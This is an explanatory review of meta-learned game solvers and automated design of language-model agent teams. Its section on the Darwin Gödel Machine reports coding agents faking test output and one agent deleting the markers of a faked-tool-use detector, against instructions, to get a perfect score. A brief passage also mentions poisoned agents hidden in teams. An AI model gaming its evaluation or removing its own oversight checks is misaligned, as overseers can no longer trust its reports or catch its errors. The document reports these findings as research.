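The simplest way to meta-learn a regret-based solver is to use a recurrent network that takes the rewards and regrets as input and outputs the next strategy. Sychrovský and colleagues built such a network, which they call a *neural online algorithm*. The outer loop trains it to keep regret low on a distribution of games, but this doesn't guarantee low regret on other games. On an unfamiliar game, it might play the same bad action forever, even as its regret grows.

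Their other design keeps regret matching and gives the network a smaller job. The network outputs a prediction $p_a$ of the next regret for each action, and the solver plays

$$\sigma_a \propto \max(R_a + p_a,\, 0).$$

The predictions can't exceed a fixed size, but the totals $R_a$ can keep growing. Suppose rock has a total regret of 100, paper has 0, and predictions must lie between -2 and 2. At most, the network can change the totals to 98 and 2, so the player still throws rock 98% of the time. Early in a game, when the totals are small, the predictions almost completely determine how the player acts.

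Farina, Kroer and Sandholm's work on predictive regret matching in 2021 turns this intuition into a bound:

$$\max_a R_a \le \sqrt{2}\,\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert r^t - p^t\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Here $r^t$ and $p^t$ are the lists of actual and predicted regrets in round $t$. Perfect predictions would give zero regret. However bad the predictions are, if they are bounded, each error is at most some constant $C$, so total regret is at most $\sqrt{2}\,C\sqrt{T}$. Average regret therefore goes to zero as $T$ grows, on every game and whatever the network has learned.

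The main test used the last betting round of no-limit Texas hold'em, known as *river poker*, with different shared cards and beliefs about the players' hands each time. This subgame has about 62,000 information sets. The solver chose a strategy only for the start of the subgame, and 1,000 iterations of CFR+ computed the consequences at every step. The table shows how many steps each method needed on average. The ordinary predictive version predicts that the last reward will recur.

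| Target exploitability | Regret matching | Predictive regret matching | Free network | Neural predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 | 36 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 158 | 18 | 16 |
| 0.06 | 212 | 261 | 41 | 26 |
| 0.02 | 615 | 793 | 157 | 118 |

Sychrovský and colleagues describe the gain as roughly tenfold. The gain over plain regret matching ranges from twentyfold at the loosest target to about fivefold at the strictest. Both networks reached the loosest target in one step, so part of what they learned was a good opening guess for river poker. That guess matters less at stricter targets.

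Each step took so long that running the network added little time. In one minute, the neural predictor reached a level that regret matching took about 26 minutes to reach. Meta-training took two days, so at 25 minutes saved per subgame, it would take about 115 subgames to make up that time. A poker program that solves a new subgame at every decision would soon reach that number.

To test the guarantee, the team meta-trained both designs on versions of rock-paper-scissors with two altered payoffs, then ran them on random three-by-three games. The free network did much worse than before, but the neural predictor kept lowering exploitability and beat regret matching.

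### Why the first meta-loss can cycle in self-play

In those experiments, the opponent always gave the best possible reply. Most large solvers instead use self-play, with a regret minimiser on each side. Sychrovský, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization*, showed that the original meta-loss doesn't work in self-play because its gradient treats the rewards as fixed. Following this gradient moves each player towards the best reply to the other's current strategy. If both players do this in rock-paper-scissors, they cycle through the three actions and never settle. The spiral in the $xy$ game had the same cause.

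The mistake also occurs in a smaller example, *matching pennies*, where each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If player 1 shows heads with probability 0.6 and player 2 with probability 0.7, player 1 would earn more by showing heads more often while player 2 stays fixed. The old gradient therefore pushes player 1's probability up from 0.6 towards 1, away from the equilibrium of 0.5.

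The repaired loss adds up each player's largest regret at every single step, and its gradient also passes through the rewards. In a zero-sum game with one decision per player, the players' actual payoffs cancel, and the sum is the exploitability of their current strategies. For probabilities $p$ and $q$ of heads, that is

$$|2p - 1| + |2q - 1|.$$

The example gives $0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6$. Lowering $p$ to 0.5 now reduces the loss, whatever player 2 is doing.

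A loss built on accumulated regret would be less reliable. If player 1 shows heads for certain in the first round and with probability 1/3 in the second, such a loss pushes the second strategy further towards tails to balance the first, whereas the repaired loss pushes the probability of heads back towards 1/2.

In games with many decisions, the repaired loss sums the regrets from all information sets, which gives only an upper bound on the quantity the outer loop is meant to reduce. The bound was often much larger than that quantity. The network also combined information from every information set, whereas ordinary CFR treats each one separately.

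The gains in self-play were smaller than the earlier tenfold improvement, partly because the hand-designed solvers are much stronger in that setting. On a version of river poker with 24,696 information sets, the neural predictor reached an exploitability of 0.05 in 44 steps, compared with 54 for CFR+ and 162 for basic CFR. The free network improved quickly at first but had not reached 0.05 after 512 steps.

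Each step with the network also took about three times as long as an ordinary step, which took 10 milliseconds, so CFR+ still took less time overall. By these figures, the neural predictor would reach 0.05 sooner than CFR+ if every step also required more than about 78 milliseconds of other work, such as running a large network that estimates how the rest of the game will go. Sychrovský and colleagues say such work typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds per step.

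The free network seemed not to converge on random games unlike those in meta-training. The neural predictor converged, but more slowly than the general-purpose solvers, so its guarantee covers the final result but not the speed. The variant that borrows the features of CFR+ needs a separate argument that it converges, because its players update one after the other. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) points out that proofs for simultaneous updates don't automatically cover alternating ones.

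The outer loop learned predictions that steered the solver but, oddly, did not accurately forecast the next regret. Regret matching depends only on the proportions between positive regret totals, so many different predictions lead to the same strategy.

### Games that are not zero-sum

When the players' payoffs don't sum to zero, low regret implies only a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, rather than a Nash equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over the players' joint actions in which no player could gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The players' actions may be correlated, as if they shared a signal, even though each player chooses separately in every round.

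A game that Lloyd Shapley described in 1964 shows the difference. Each player has three actions, arranged in a cycle. Player 1 earns 1 when the actions match, and player 2 earns 1 when its action is the one after player 1's in the cycle. Regret minimisers tend to cycle through the six combinations in which somebody wins, spending a sixth of the time on each. Both players then average 1/2, while playing any one action throughout would earn 1/3. But if each player independently used its own average strategy, all nine combinations would be equally likely and both would earn 1/3.

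Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning*, trained the neural predictor to reduce this correlation. Their meta-loss compares the distribution $d$ of results over all rounds so far with the distribution $\mu$ that would arise if each player independently used its average strategy:

$$\epsilon = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,\mu).$$

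In Shapley's game, $d$ gives each of the six combinations 1/6 while $\mu$ gives it 1/9, so $\epsilon = \ln 1.5$, about 0.41. It is zero when there is no correlation. The *Nash gap*, the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone, then obeys

$$\text{Nash gap} \le O(1/\sqrt{T}) + 2M\sqrt{2\epsilon},$$

where $M$ is the largest possible payoff or loss. Faster regret minimisers shrink only the first term, a limitation that *When Are We Near Nash?* (2026) also stresses. The bound is demanding. With $M = 1$, keeping the second term below 0.01 requires $\epsilon$ below about 0.0000125.

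The uniform averages are an equilibrium of Shapley's original game, so the researchers changed one payoff at random to remove the symmetry. They also changed Leduc poker so that players who tie get back only part of their bets. The table shows the share of games in which each solver reached a given Nash gap. The "plus" version of the predictor includes the features of CFR+, and the hand-designed column gives the best of ten variants in each row.

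| Games and target gap | Best hand-designed | Neural predictor | Neural predictor, plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered Shapley, 0.001 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Altered Shapley, 0.00001 | 25% | 14% | 100% |
| Altered Leduc, 0.001 | 87% | 73% | 98% |
| Altered Leduc, 0.00001 | 16% | 73% | 96% |

The best hand-designed solver does about as well as the learned one at moderate precision, but the learned one does better when the solution has to be very close to an equilibrium. In three-player Leduc poker, the outer loop trained on that game alone and reached a gap of 0.001, compared with 0.004 for CFR+. Sychrovský and colleagues believe this is the closest approximation anyone has found. The outer loop is effectively part of the solver here, since there is no new game for the rule to transfer to.

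The guarantee still covers only coarse correlated equilibria, and any result beyond that depends on the meta-training games. When the team meta-trained the solver with the altered Shapley payoff between 0 and 0.5 and then tested it on values between -1 and 0, it could no longer find the Nash equilibrium.

### Solver code from a language model

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the solver's source code instead of training a network. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the edits. For CFR, the edits could change how regrets accumulate, how they become a strategy, and how the strategies enter the average. For PSRO, they could change how PSRO chooses the mix during training and, separately, how it chooses the final mix.

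AlphaEvolve scored every candidate by its exploitability on four small games: three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel and five-sided Liar's Dice. Goofspiel is a bidding game, and in Liar's Dice players bluff about hidden dice. CFR candidates ran for 1,000 iterations and PSRO candidates for 100. The full evaluation used these four games and 14 others, with up to 347,810 information sets.

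The search started from CFR+ and produced *Volatility-Adaptive Discounted CFR*, or VAD-CFR. It discounts old regrets more heavily when recent regrets have been large, and multiplies new positive regrets by 1.1. It predicts the next regret totals before choosing a strategy, and leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average strategy. Compared with seven hand-designed versions of CFR, VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games and was in the top three on all 18. Four of the 18 were training games, so it came first on at least 11 of the 14 others.

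### Parts that fit only the training games

Li and colleagues then removed one feature at a time. They scored each removal by the change in the base-10 logarithm of exploitability, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. A score of -1 means exploitability rose tenfold. The scores are interquartile means.

| Version | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for volatility | -0.842 | -0.029 |
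| No boost for new regrets | -0.954 | -0.204 |
| No prediction | -7.029 | -0.905 |
| Same forgetting rate for positive and negative regrets | -4.192 | -1.065 |
| Averaging from the first iteration | -5.256 | -2.003 |
| WOP-CFR | -0.802 | +0.119 |

Removing the volatility adjustment, after which VAD-CFR is named, made exploitability about seven times higher on the training games but only 7% higher on the test games. The last three features helped on both sets. Li and colleagues kept only those three to make *Warm-started Optimistic Predictive CFR*, or WOP-CFR. Its exploitability was about six times higher than VAD-CFR's on the training games but 24% lower on the test games.

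That is a clear example of overfitting in code. The exact size of the improvement is less certain, because with four training games an interquartile mean is just the average of the middle two. The test scores also helped show which features were worth keeping, so the test games were no longer completely new when they were used to evaluate WOP-CFR.

The simpler solver fits in a few lines. It updates each total by

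$$R^t = d\,R^{t-1} + r^t, \qquad d = \begin{cases} \dfrac{t^{1.5}}{t^{1.5}+1} & \text{if } R^{t-1} \ge 0,\\[2ex] \dfrac{t^{-0.1}}{t^{-0.1}+1} & \text{if } R^{t-1} < 0,\end{cases}$$

and chooses actions by

$$\sigma^{t+1} \propto \max\Big(0,\; d\,R^t + \frac{r^t}{1+t/100}\Big)^{1.5},$$

where $d$ now depends on the sign of $R^t$. The power of 1.5 favours the leading action. If the values inside the brackets are 4 and 1, the probabilities are 89% and 11% instead of 80% and 20%. After the first 500 iterations, the strategy at iteration $t$ enters the average with weight $t^2$.

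Because the code is readable, we can check how much of this is new. The exponent 1.5 for positive regrets and the weight $t^2$ are the standard settings of DCFR. Li and colleagues call the treatment of negative regrets extreme, but DCFR normally keeps half of a negative total at each iteration, while WOP-CFR keeps 39% at iteration 100 and 33% at iteration 1,000. Their experiment compared the new setting with treating positive and negative regrets equally, which DCFR doesn't do, so the experiment doesn't show that the change from DCFR helped.

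Leaving the first 500 iterations out of the average strategy also suits a solver that stops at 1,000. If WOP-CFR stopped after 400, it would have no average strategy. The test games could not have revealed this weakness, because the solvers ran for 1,000 iterations on every game. Li and colleagues measured overfitting to particular games, but a rule can also overfit to the length of the run.

### Simplifying the evolved PSRO

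The PSRO search produced *Smoothed Hybrid Optimistic Regret PSRO* (SHOR-PSRO), which blends a form of regret matching with a mix that favours whichever strategy is currently best. The blend changes as the population grows, and a bonus encourages variety. Different code chooses the final mix. Li and colleagues simplified this algorithm too, as *Projection Matching PSRO* (PM-PSRO).

| Version | Training games | Test games |
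|---|---|---|
| No regret matching | -2.292 | -1.268 |
| Regret matching only, no blend | -0.069 | +0.020 |
| No schedule for the blend and bonus | -0.104 | +0.016 |
| Training code also chooses the final mix | +0.224 | +0.021 |
| PM-PSRO | -0.038 | +0.059 |

Nearly all of the algorithm's performance comes from regret matching. Most of the other parts improved the training scores slightly but did not improve the test scores. Removing the separate code for the final mix lowered exploitability by about 40% even on the training games, so some of the complexity was clutter that the search had failed to remove rather than overfitting.

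PM-PSRO replaces an action's regret with its payoff minus the plain average payoff of the whole population. Compared with the hand-designed methods, PM-PSRO and SHOR-PSRO each had the lowest exploitability on 12 of the 18 games. Both also beat those methods on random games with three to five players and 20 to 100 actions, with a thousand games for each size. These results are good evidence of transfer because the random games are not card or dice games.

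PM-PSRO can still fail on a very easy problem. Suppose three strategies have payoffs of 3, 2 and 0, whatever the opponent does. The average is 5/3, which the first two exceed by 4/3 and 1/3, so PM-PSRO plays them 80% and 20% of the time. These proportions never change, so the player keeps getting 0.2 less per round than it would by playing only the first strategy. Ordinary regret matching switches entirely to the first strategy after two rounds. PM-PSRO's selection rule is therefore not a regret minimiser, although it resembles one. Li and colleagues say they have no proof of convergence for either of the simplified solvers.

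### Guarantees, readability and transfer

| Method | Guarantee on a new game | Can a person read the rule? | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Auto-Curricula | none | no | Kuhn to Leduc poker, larger games of the same type |
| Neural predictor | low regret, so a Nash equilibrium if the game is two-player and zero-sum | only the part around the network | converges on new games, but may be slow |
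| Simplified AlphaEvolve code | none proved | yes | 14 test games, plus random games for PM-PSRO |

The neural predictor is the strongest choice for a poker program that solves thousands of similar subgames, because specialisation helps there and the guarantee limits the damage when a subgame is unusual. WOP-CFR looks better for a single unfamiliar game of moderate size, because users don't have to meta-train it and can inspect and change its settings.

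AlphaEvolve's results come from one run of the search, so another run might find different features or none as good. The simplification also relied on people to decide what to keep. Li and colleagues recommend having the language model propose combinations of mechanisms and having researchers test and simplify them.

Hand-designed solvers have meanwhile improved. Sullins (2026), in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, proved that a version of regret matching keeps total regret below a constant in two-player zero-sum matrix games, however many rounds it plays. The exploitability of the average strategies therefore falls as $1/T$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate guaranteed for the neural predictor. The solver uses the previous round's payoffs as its forecast, so it needs no meta-training.

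### Mixed motives, more players and larger games

None of these outer loops rewards cooperation. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection would be an acceptable solution even for the general-sum version. Sychrovský and colleagues suggest changing its meta-loss to favour a high total payoff, but they don't test this. Even if the change led to a good coarse correlated equilibrium, the players might not be able to sustain it independently.

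With three or more players, low exploitability guarantees less, even if the payoffs sum to zero. It doesn't protect a player when two others change their strategies together, and strategies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined. The evidence for such games is also limited. The AlphaEvolve study includes three poker games with three or four players, and its random games have at most five players.

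The most immediate limit is game size. Calculating exact exploitability requires a pass through the whole game, so Li and colleagues kept to games with fewer than 350,000 information sets. They also used exact best responses in PSRO and did not compare their solvers with methods that use neural networks to handle larger games.

For larger games, the same group stopped using exploitability as the score. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), language models wrote code for searching ahead during play, and a separate process wrote knowledge about each game, such as estimates of who was winning. The outer loop compared each candidate search with a standard search that had the same knowledge, so that a weak search would not score well just because its game knowledge was good. The opponents became stronger as the candidates improved.

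The team tested the resulting searches against 15 established methods in more than 400 environments, and the searches beat most of those methods. These ratings depend on the opponents in the tournament. A program can finish first and still have a weakness that none of those opponents exploits. The rock-paper-scissors program Greenberg could have such a weakness.

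## Searching for the design of language-model agent teams

A language model can write the program that controls other language models, just as AlphaEvolve's model writes code for a game solver. In this field, an *agent* is a language model together with the text and code around it, including its *prompt* (the instructions it reads), its tools, any memory it keeps between tasks, and a program that controls when to call the model and what to do with the reply. In a team, the program also sets which agents read each other's messages. The outer loop changes this text and code but not the models' weights.

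### A model that writes agents

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, set out a form of this search, often called ADAS, that several later systems have copied. Each candidate is a Python function that takes a task and returns an answer, calling a language model along the way. Another language model, the *meta agent*, writes the candidates:

1. The archive starts with known designs, such as *chain of thought*, where the model reasons in steps before answering, or a debate between several copies of the model.
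2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes the code. It then reviews its work twice to check that the design is new.
3. The new agent answers a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent gets up to five chances to repair it.
4. The agent joins the archive with its score, and the next round begins.

Weak agents stay in the archive because a later design may reuse their parts. Hu and colleagues tested this on small puzzles from ARC, where the solver must work out from a few examples how one grid turns into another. GPT-4 wrote the agents over 25 rounds, and the agents ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. The best agent checked its answers using varied feedback, specialised critics and imitated human feedback, three ideas that had first appeared separately in rounds 5, 11 and 12.

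In a separate search on a maths benchmark, the discovered agents beat the hand-designed ones by 14.4 percentage points. These agents also kept a large lead on other maths tests and on reading comprehension.

Chance can decide which agent looks best in such a search. The ARC validation set had 20 questions, and each agent answered them five times. If 25 agents each had a true accuracy of 50% and gave 100 independent answers, the luckiest would still score about 60%. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran ADAS with GPT-5 on difficult science questions and found that accuracy often peaked early and then fell. They concluded that the gains came from lucky rounds more than from steadily improving designs.

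### Coding agents that edit their own code

The meta agent in ADAS never changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removed the separate meta agent and had coding agents edit their own code, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the theoretical system it is named after, rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help.

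The first agent had a command line and a crude file editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive. A separate model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, which the parent then writes into a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and it joins the archive if it can still edit code. The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

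$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks the agent solves and $n$ is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine such children gets a weight of 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that solves only 20%. The search therefore keeps returning to neglected agents.

The DGM ran for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source Python projects, and separately on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The table compares the DGM with three restricted versions.

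| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before the search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These Polyglot scores come from the 50 tasks used in the search. On the full benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%, so some of the apparent gain was specific to those 50 tasks.

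On SWE-bench, the version with a fixed editor gained 19 of the full system's 30 points, which leaves 11 that self-editing might explain. However, the full run cost about $22,000, more than twice the roughly $10,000 spent on each of the versions with a fixed editor or no archive. The system discovered an editing tool that replaces an exact piece of text, and a routine that attempts a task several times and asks another model to choose the best result. The routine is more accurate partly because it uses more computation, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run.

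The gains carry over to other models for some agents but not for others. The table compares the performance of the first agent and the discovered one when they run on models that the search did not use to test them.

| Benchmark and new model | First agent | Discovered agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
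| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues present all four results as evidence of transfer, but the Polyglot gains are only slightly more than one point. The agent behind those gains may mostly have compensated for weaknesses in o3-mini, the model it ran on during the search.

### An agent that removed the evidence

The coding agents sometimes produced text that looked like test output, including a passing result, when no test had run. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that this false record stayed in the agent's context, and the agent later treated its code as tested.

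Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM again to see if it could fix this, scoring agents on how well they avoided faking tool use. Whenever a tool really ran, the program added a marker to the record. If a marker appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model must have been imitating a tool. One agent reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after two edits, but it did so by deleting the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector could no longer catch faked tool use.

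The researchers caught this by reading the edits. They had hidden the detector's code from the agents, which cheated more often when the code was visible. An agent that edits its own logging can change the evidence that determines its score. DiscoRL's outer loop did not have this problem because its learning rule could not change how an Atari game counts points.

### Searching over whole teams

ADAS can produce programs in which several agents work together, but it starts a new search for each kind of task. *Skill-MAS* (Lin, Yang and Qin, 2026) instead searches for a written guide to building teams. The guide covers how to divide a task, what role and information to give each agent, and how to connect the agents. A frozen language model uses the guide to build a team for each task it receives.

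The system runs several teams on every validation task and prioritizes tasks with low or inconsistent scores. A task's priority is the average of how low and how inconsistent its scores are, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose four runs score 1, 1, 0 and 0 on the first task, 0 every time on the second, and 1 every time on the third. The priorities are then 0.75, 0.5 and 0. Putting the inconsistent task first is sensible because a language model can compare that task's good and bad runs and find where they diverged. The model then looks for problems that recur across tasks and rewrites the guide.

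Lin and colleagues tested four language models on research reports, advanced maths, questions that require searching many documents, and simulated everyday services. They report better performance for the money than five earlier methods. They also say that a finished guide helps on new tasks and with other language models, which is the broadest transfer among the team searches. But all five earlier methods also design teams automatically, so beating them doesn't show that a team was necessary.

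Credit assignment is another difficulty, as it was for Badger's experts, because you can't tell from a team's score which members helped. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* (2026) introduces CATS, a search in which a language model compares transcripts from different teams and gives each agent positive or negative credit. The search then strengthens or removes links between agents without changing the agents themselves. On two coding benchmarks, it found teams that were more accurate on average and used fewer tokens than those found by a search that tested the same number of candidates but used only team scores.

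In a question-answering test, CATS excluded every deliberately "poisoned" agent in all its runs. Random search kept some of them and still reached similar accuracy. A team can therefore score well even with a harmful agent in it, and that agent might cause problems later on a different task.

*MAS-Orchestra* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the model that assembles the team. The trained model can then produce teams with little compute. In one comparison, MAS-Orchestra needed 51 model calls, while an earlier trained system needed 228. For some questions it chose only two agents, one to search and one to write the answer, so an outer loop that can choose a team's size may settle on a very small team.

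### One agent with the same budget

A team calls its models many times, and extra calls can improve accuracy without any teamwork. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If it answers five times independently and the majority answer is used, accuracy rises to about 68%. A fair comparison between a team and a single agent therefore has to give both similar resources.

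Jwalapuram and colleagues compared six automatic design methods, including ADAS and MAS-Orchestra, with taking the majority vote of five answers from one model. They tested four models on science, maths, programming and document-search benchmarks. The majority vote usually did at least as well as the designed teams, often for less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was advanced maths with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where some teams did clearly better.

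The designs help explain this. Of 14 final workflows from AFlow, a method that searches over code, seven just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. In another method, DyLAN, agents using GPT-5 agreed immediately in over 90% of cases. Giving DyLAN's agents specialised roles didn't help, as they scored 53.4%, compared with 54.4% for a team of identical general assistants.

A poor choice of tasks could also make teams look useless. Jwalapuram and colleagues therefore built a task that suits a team. The solver has to find several investors' trades in long price tables, calculate when each investor could reach a profit target, and compare the dates. With GPT-5, majority voting answered 57.0% correctly. The best method for designing teams automatically scored 6 points higher at 1.9 times the cost. A team the researchers designed themselves reached 96.5% at about the same cost as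 voting.

Good teams therefore exist for this task, but the automatic searches failed to find them. Part of the human-designed team's advantage probably came from ordinary Python code, which coordinated the agents and made the final comparison without a language model. The same design did not help GPT-4o, which kept making retrieval and arithmetic errors. *Unified-MAS* (2026) also found that teams designed by people for a particular task beat automatically designed ones in nearly every setting. It made existing automatic methods better and cheaper by first generating specialised components for each field.

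*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compares two searches that used the same frozen 7-billion-parameter model and the same total number of model calls. One search evolved the prompt of a single agent, and the other evolved three prompts for a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. The table shows the results on 134 simulated household tasks.

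| System | Tasks completed | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved single agent | 75.4% | 18.0 |
| Evolved team | 76.9% | 32.2 |

The difference is two tasks, well within chance, even though the team used 1.8 times as many calls when tested. The search improved the executor's prompt but produced no instructions for the planner or the critic, so both kept their default behaviour, and the critic never changed the executor's decision. When Dylan and colleagues let the team's search use two to three times as many calls, the team and the single agent tied at 73.9%. On a shopping benchmark, the team did slightly worse. These results come from one small model, which may not have been able to play three different roles well.

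There is also a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do well. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that a team produces from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. But a model may use a short summary better than a long, cluttered text, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive in such cases. The inequality also doesn't apply if the agents bring in something new, for example by searching different documents or running tests.

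One study compared a single agent with five hand-designed team structures on questions that require combining several facts. With 500 tokens of reasoning for each system, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best team structure, a debate, averaged 38.0%. With only 100 tokens, the debate led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but the models could hardly reason on that budget. At larger budgets, the single agent was always the best system or statistically tied with the best.

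Research tasks, which leave more room for dividing the work, give mixed results. *The Weight of Teamwork* (2026) compared groups of five agents searching for scientific laws with a fixed number of calls. Groups in which every agent could communicate with every other, or in which all communicated through one central agent, showed no clear improvement over agents working independently. Groups that passed messages around a ring did worse. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) found that parallel agents worked best for broad, shallow searches under time pressure. A team of expert agents broke down more often but did better at complicated redesigns when given more computing time.

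On this evidence, automatic team design has not been worth its cost on most standard benchmarks. However, the large audit found gains mostly with the more capable models, and the strongest model it tested was from 2025.

### Which searches have found a learning rule

A workflow found by ADAS handles every new task the same way, however many it has already attempted, so it corresponds to a policy rather than a learning rule. The teams that CATS selects are fixed in the same sense. The guide in Skill-MAS is more general because it produces a different team for each task, but it stops changing once the search ends, and people designed the procedure that revises it.

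The clearest case of a discovered learning rule is a search over memory. Xiong, Hu and Clune (2026), in *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*, introduced ALMA, where the meta agent writes two pieces of code. One decides what to store after each experience, and the other decides what to retrieve for a new task. If $m_k$ is the stored memory and $D_k$ the latest experience, the first has the form

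$$m_{k+1} = U_{\eta}(m_k, D_k),$$

which is the same as the learning rule at the start of the report, with memory in place of the learner's parameters. Here $\eta$ is program code. The outer loop gives an agent one set of tasks to collect experience from, then scores it on another set.

ALMA tried 43 designs for each of four text-based games. The table shows average success rates. The searches used GPT-5-nano as the agent's model, and only the final tests used GPT-5-mini.

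| Memory | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 41.1% |
| Best hand-designed | 8.6% | 48.6% |
| Discovered | 12.3% | 53.9% |

Xiong and colleagues say the discovered designs beat every hand-designed one. They do on average, but on the puzzle game Baba Is AI with GPT-5-mini, one hand-designed memory scored 38.0% and the discovered one 33.3%. In ALFWorld, a game of household tasks, the discovered design generally did better when it had more experience to draw on. This suggests the agent was learning from its memory and not just benefiting from advice written into the code.

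Each game had its own search, so the rules are specialised to that game. The designs for household tasks and text adventures store object locations, while those for puzzles and dungeons store strategies. The results show that a discovered memory can work with a stronger model, but they don't show that one design works across all four games.

A procedure for revising an agent can also be a learning rule. The DGM's agents became better at editing code, which improved part of this procedure, but the step that suggested what to edit stayed fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts that step inside the program that agents can edit. This resembles Schmidhuber's 1987 proposal to apply improvement to itself, without a separate program for each level. The agents added ways to remember earlier attempts and track performance, which helped them plan later edits.

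The team then took improvement procedures developed on paper reviewing and robot reward design, and used them to build agents that grade Olympiad maths solutions. The procedures still worked well, and almost all the benefit came from them rather than from the task-solving code transferred with them. This is good evidence that a procedure for revising behaviour can transfer between tasks. The main experiments still used a hand-written method for choosing parents and fixed tests, and the team says these experiments do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

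*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors to the DGM. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates agents partly by their descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) presents another successor, which evolves groups of agents rather than individual agents and lets group members reuse each other's experience during the search. Its gains carried over to both GPT and Claude models. Sharing experience brings the method closer to collective learning, but its designers built the sharing into the framework, and the search mainly improved workflows and tools.

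ALMA and Hyperagents each discovered something like a learning rule, but neither tested it in a team whose members learn from one another. Team members with fixed weights and no memory between tasks don't change after the search ends, so the outer loop avoids most of the non-stationarity that affected Disco103. Giving every member a memory like ALMA's would bring the non-stationarity back, because what each agent stored would depend on how the others behaved and would change how it treated them.
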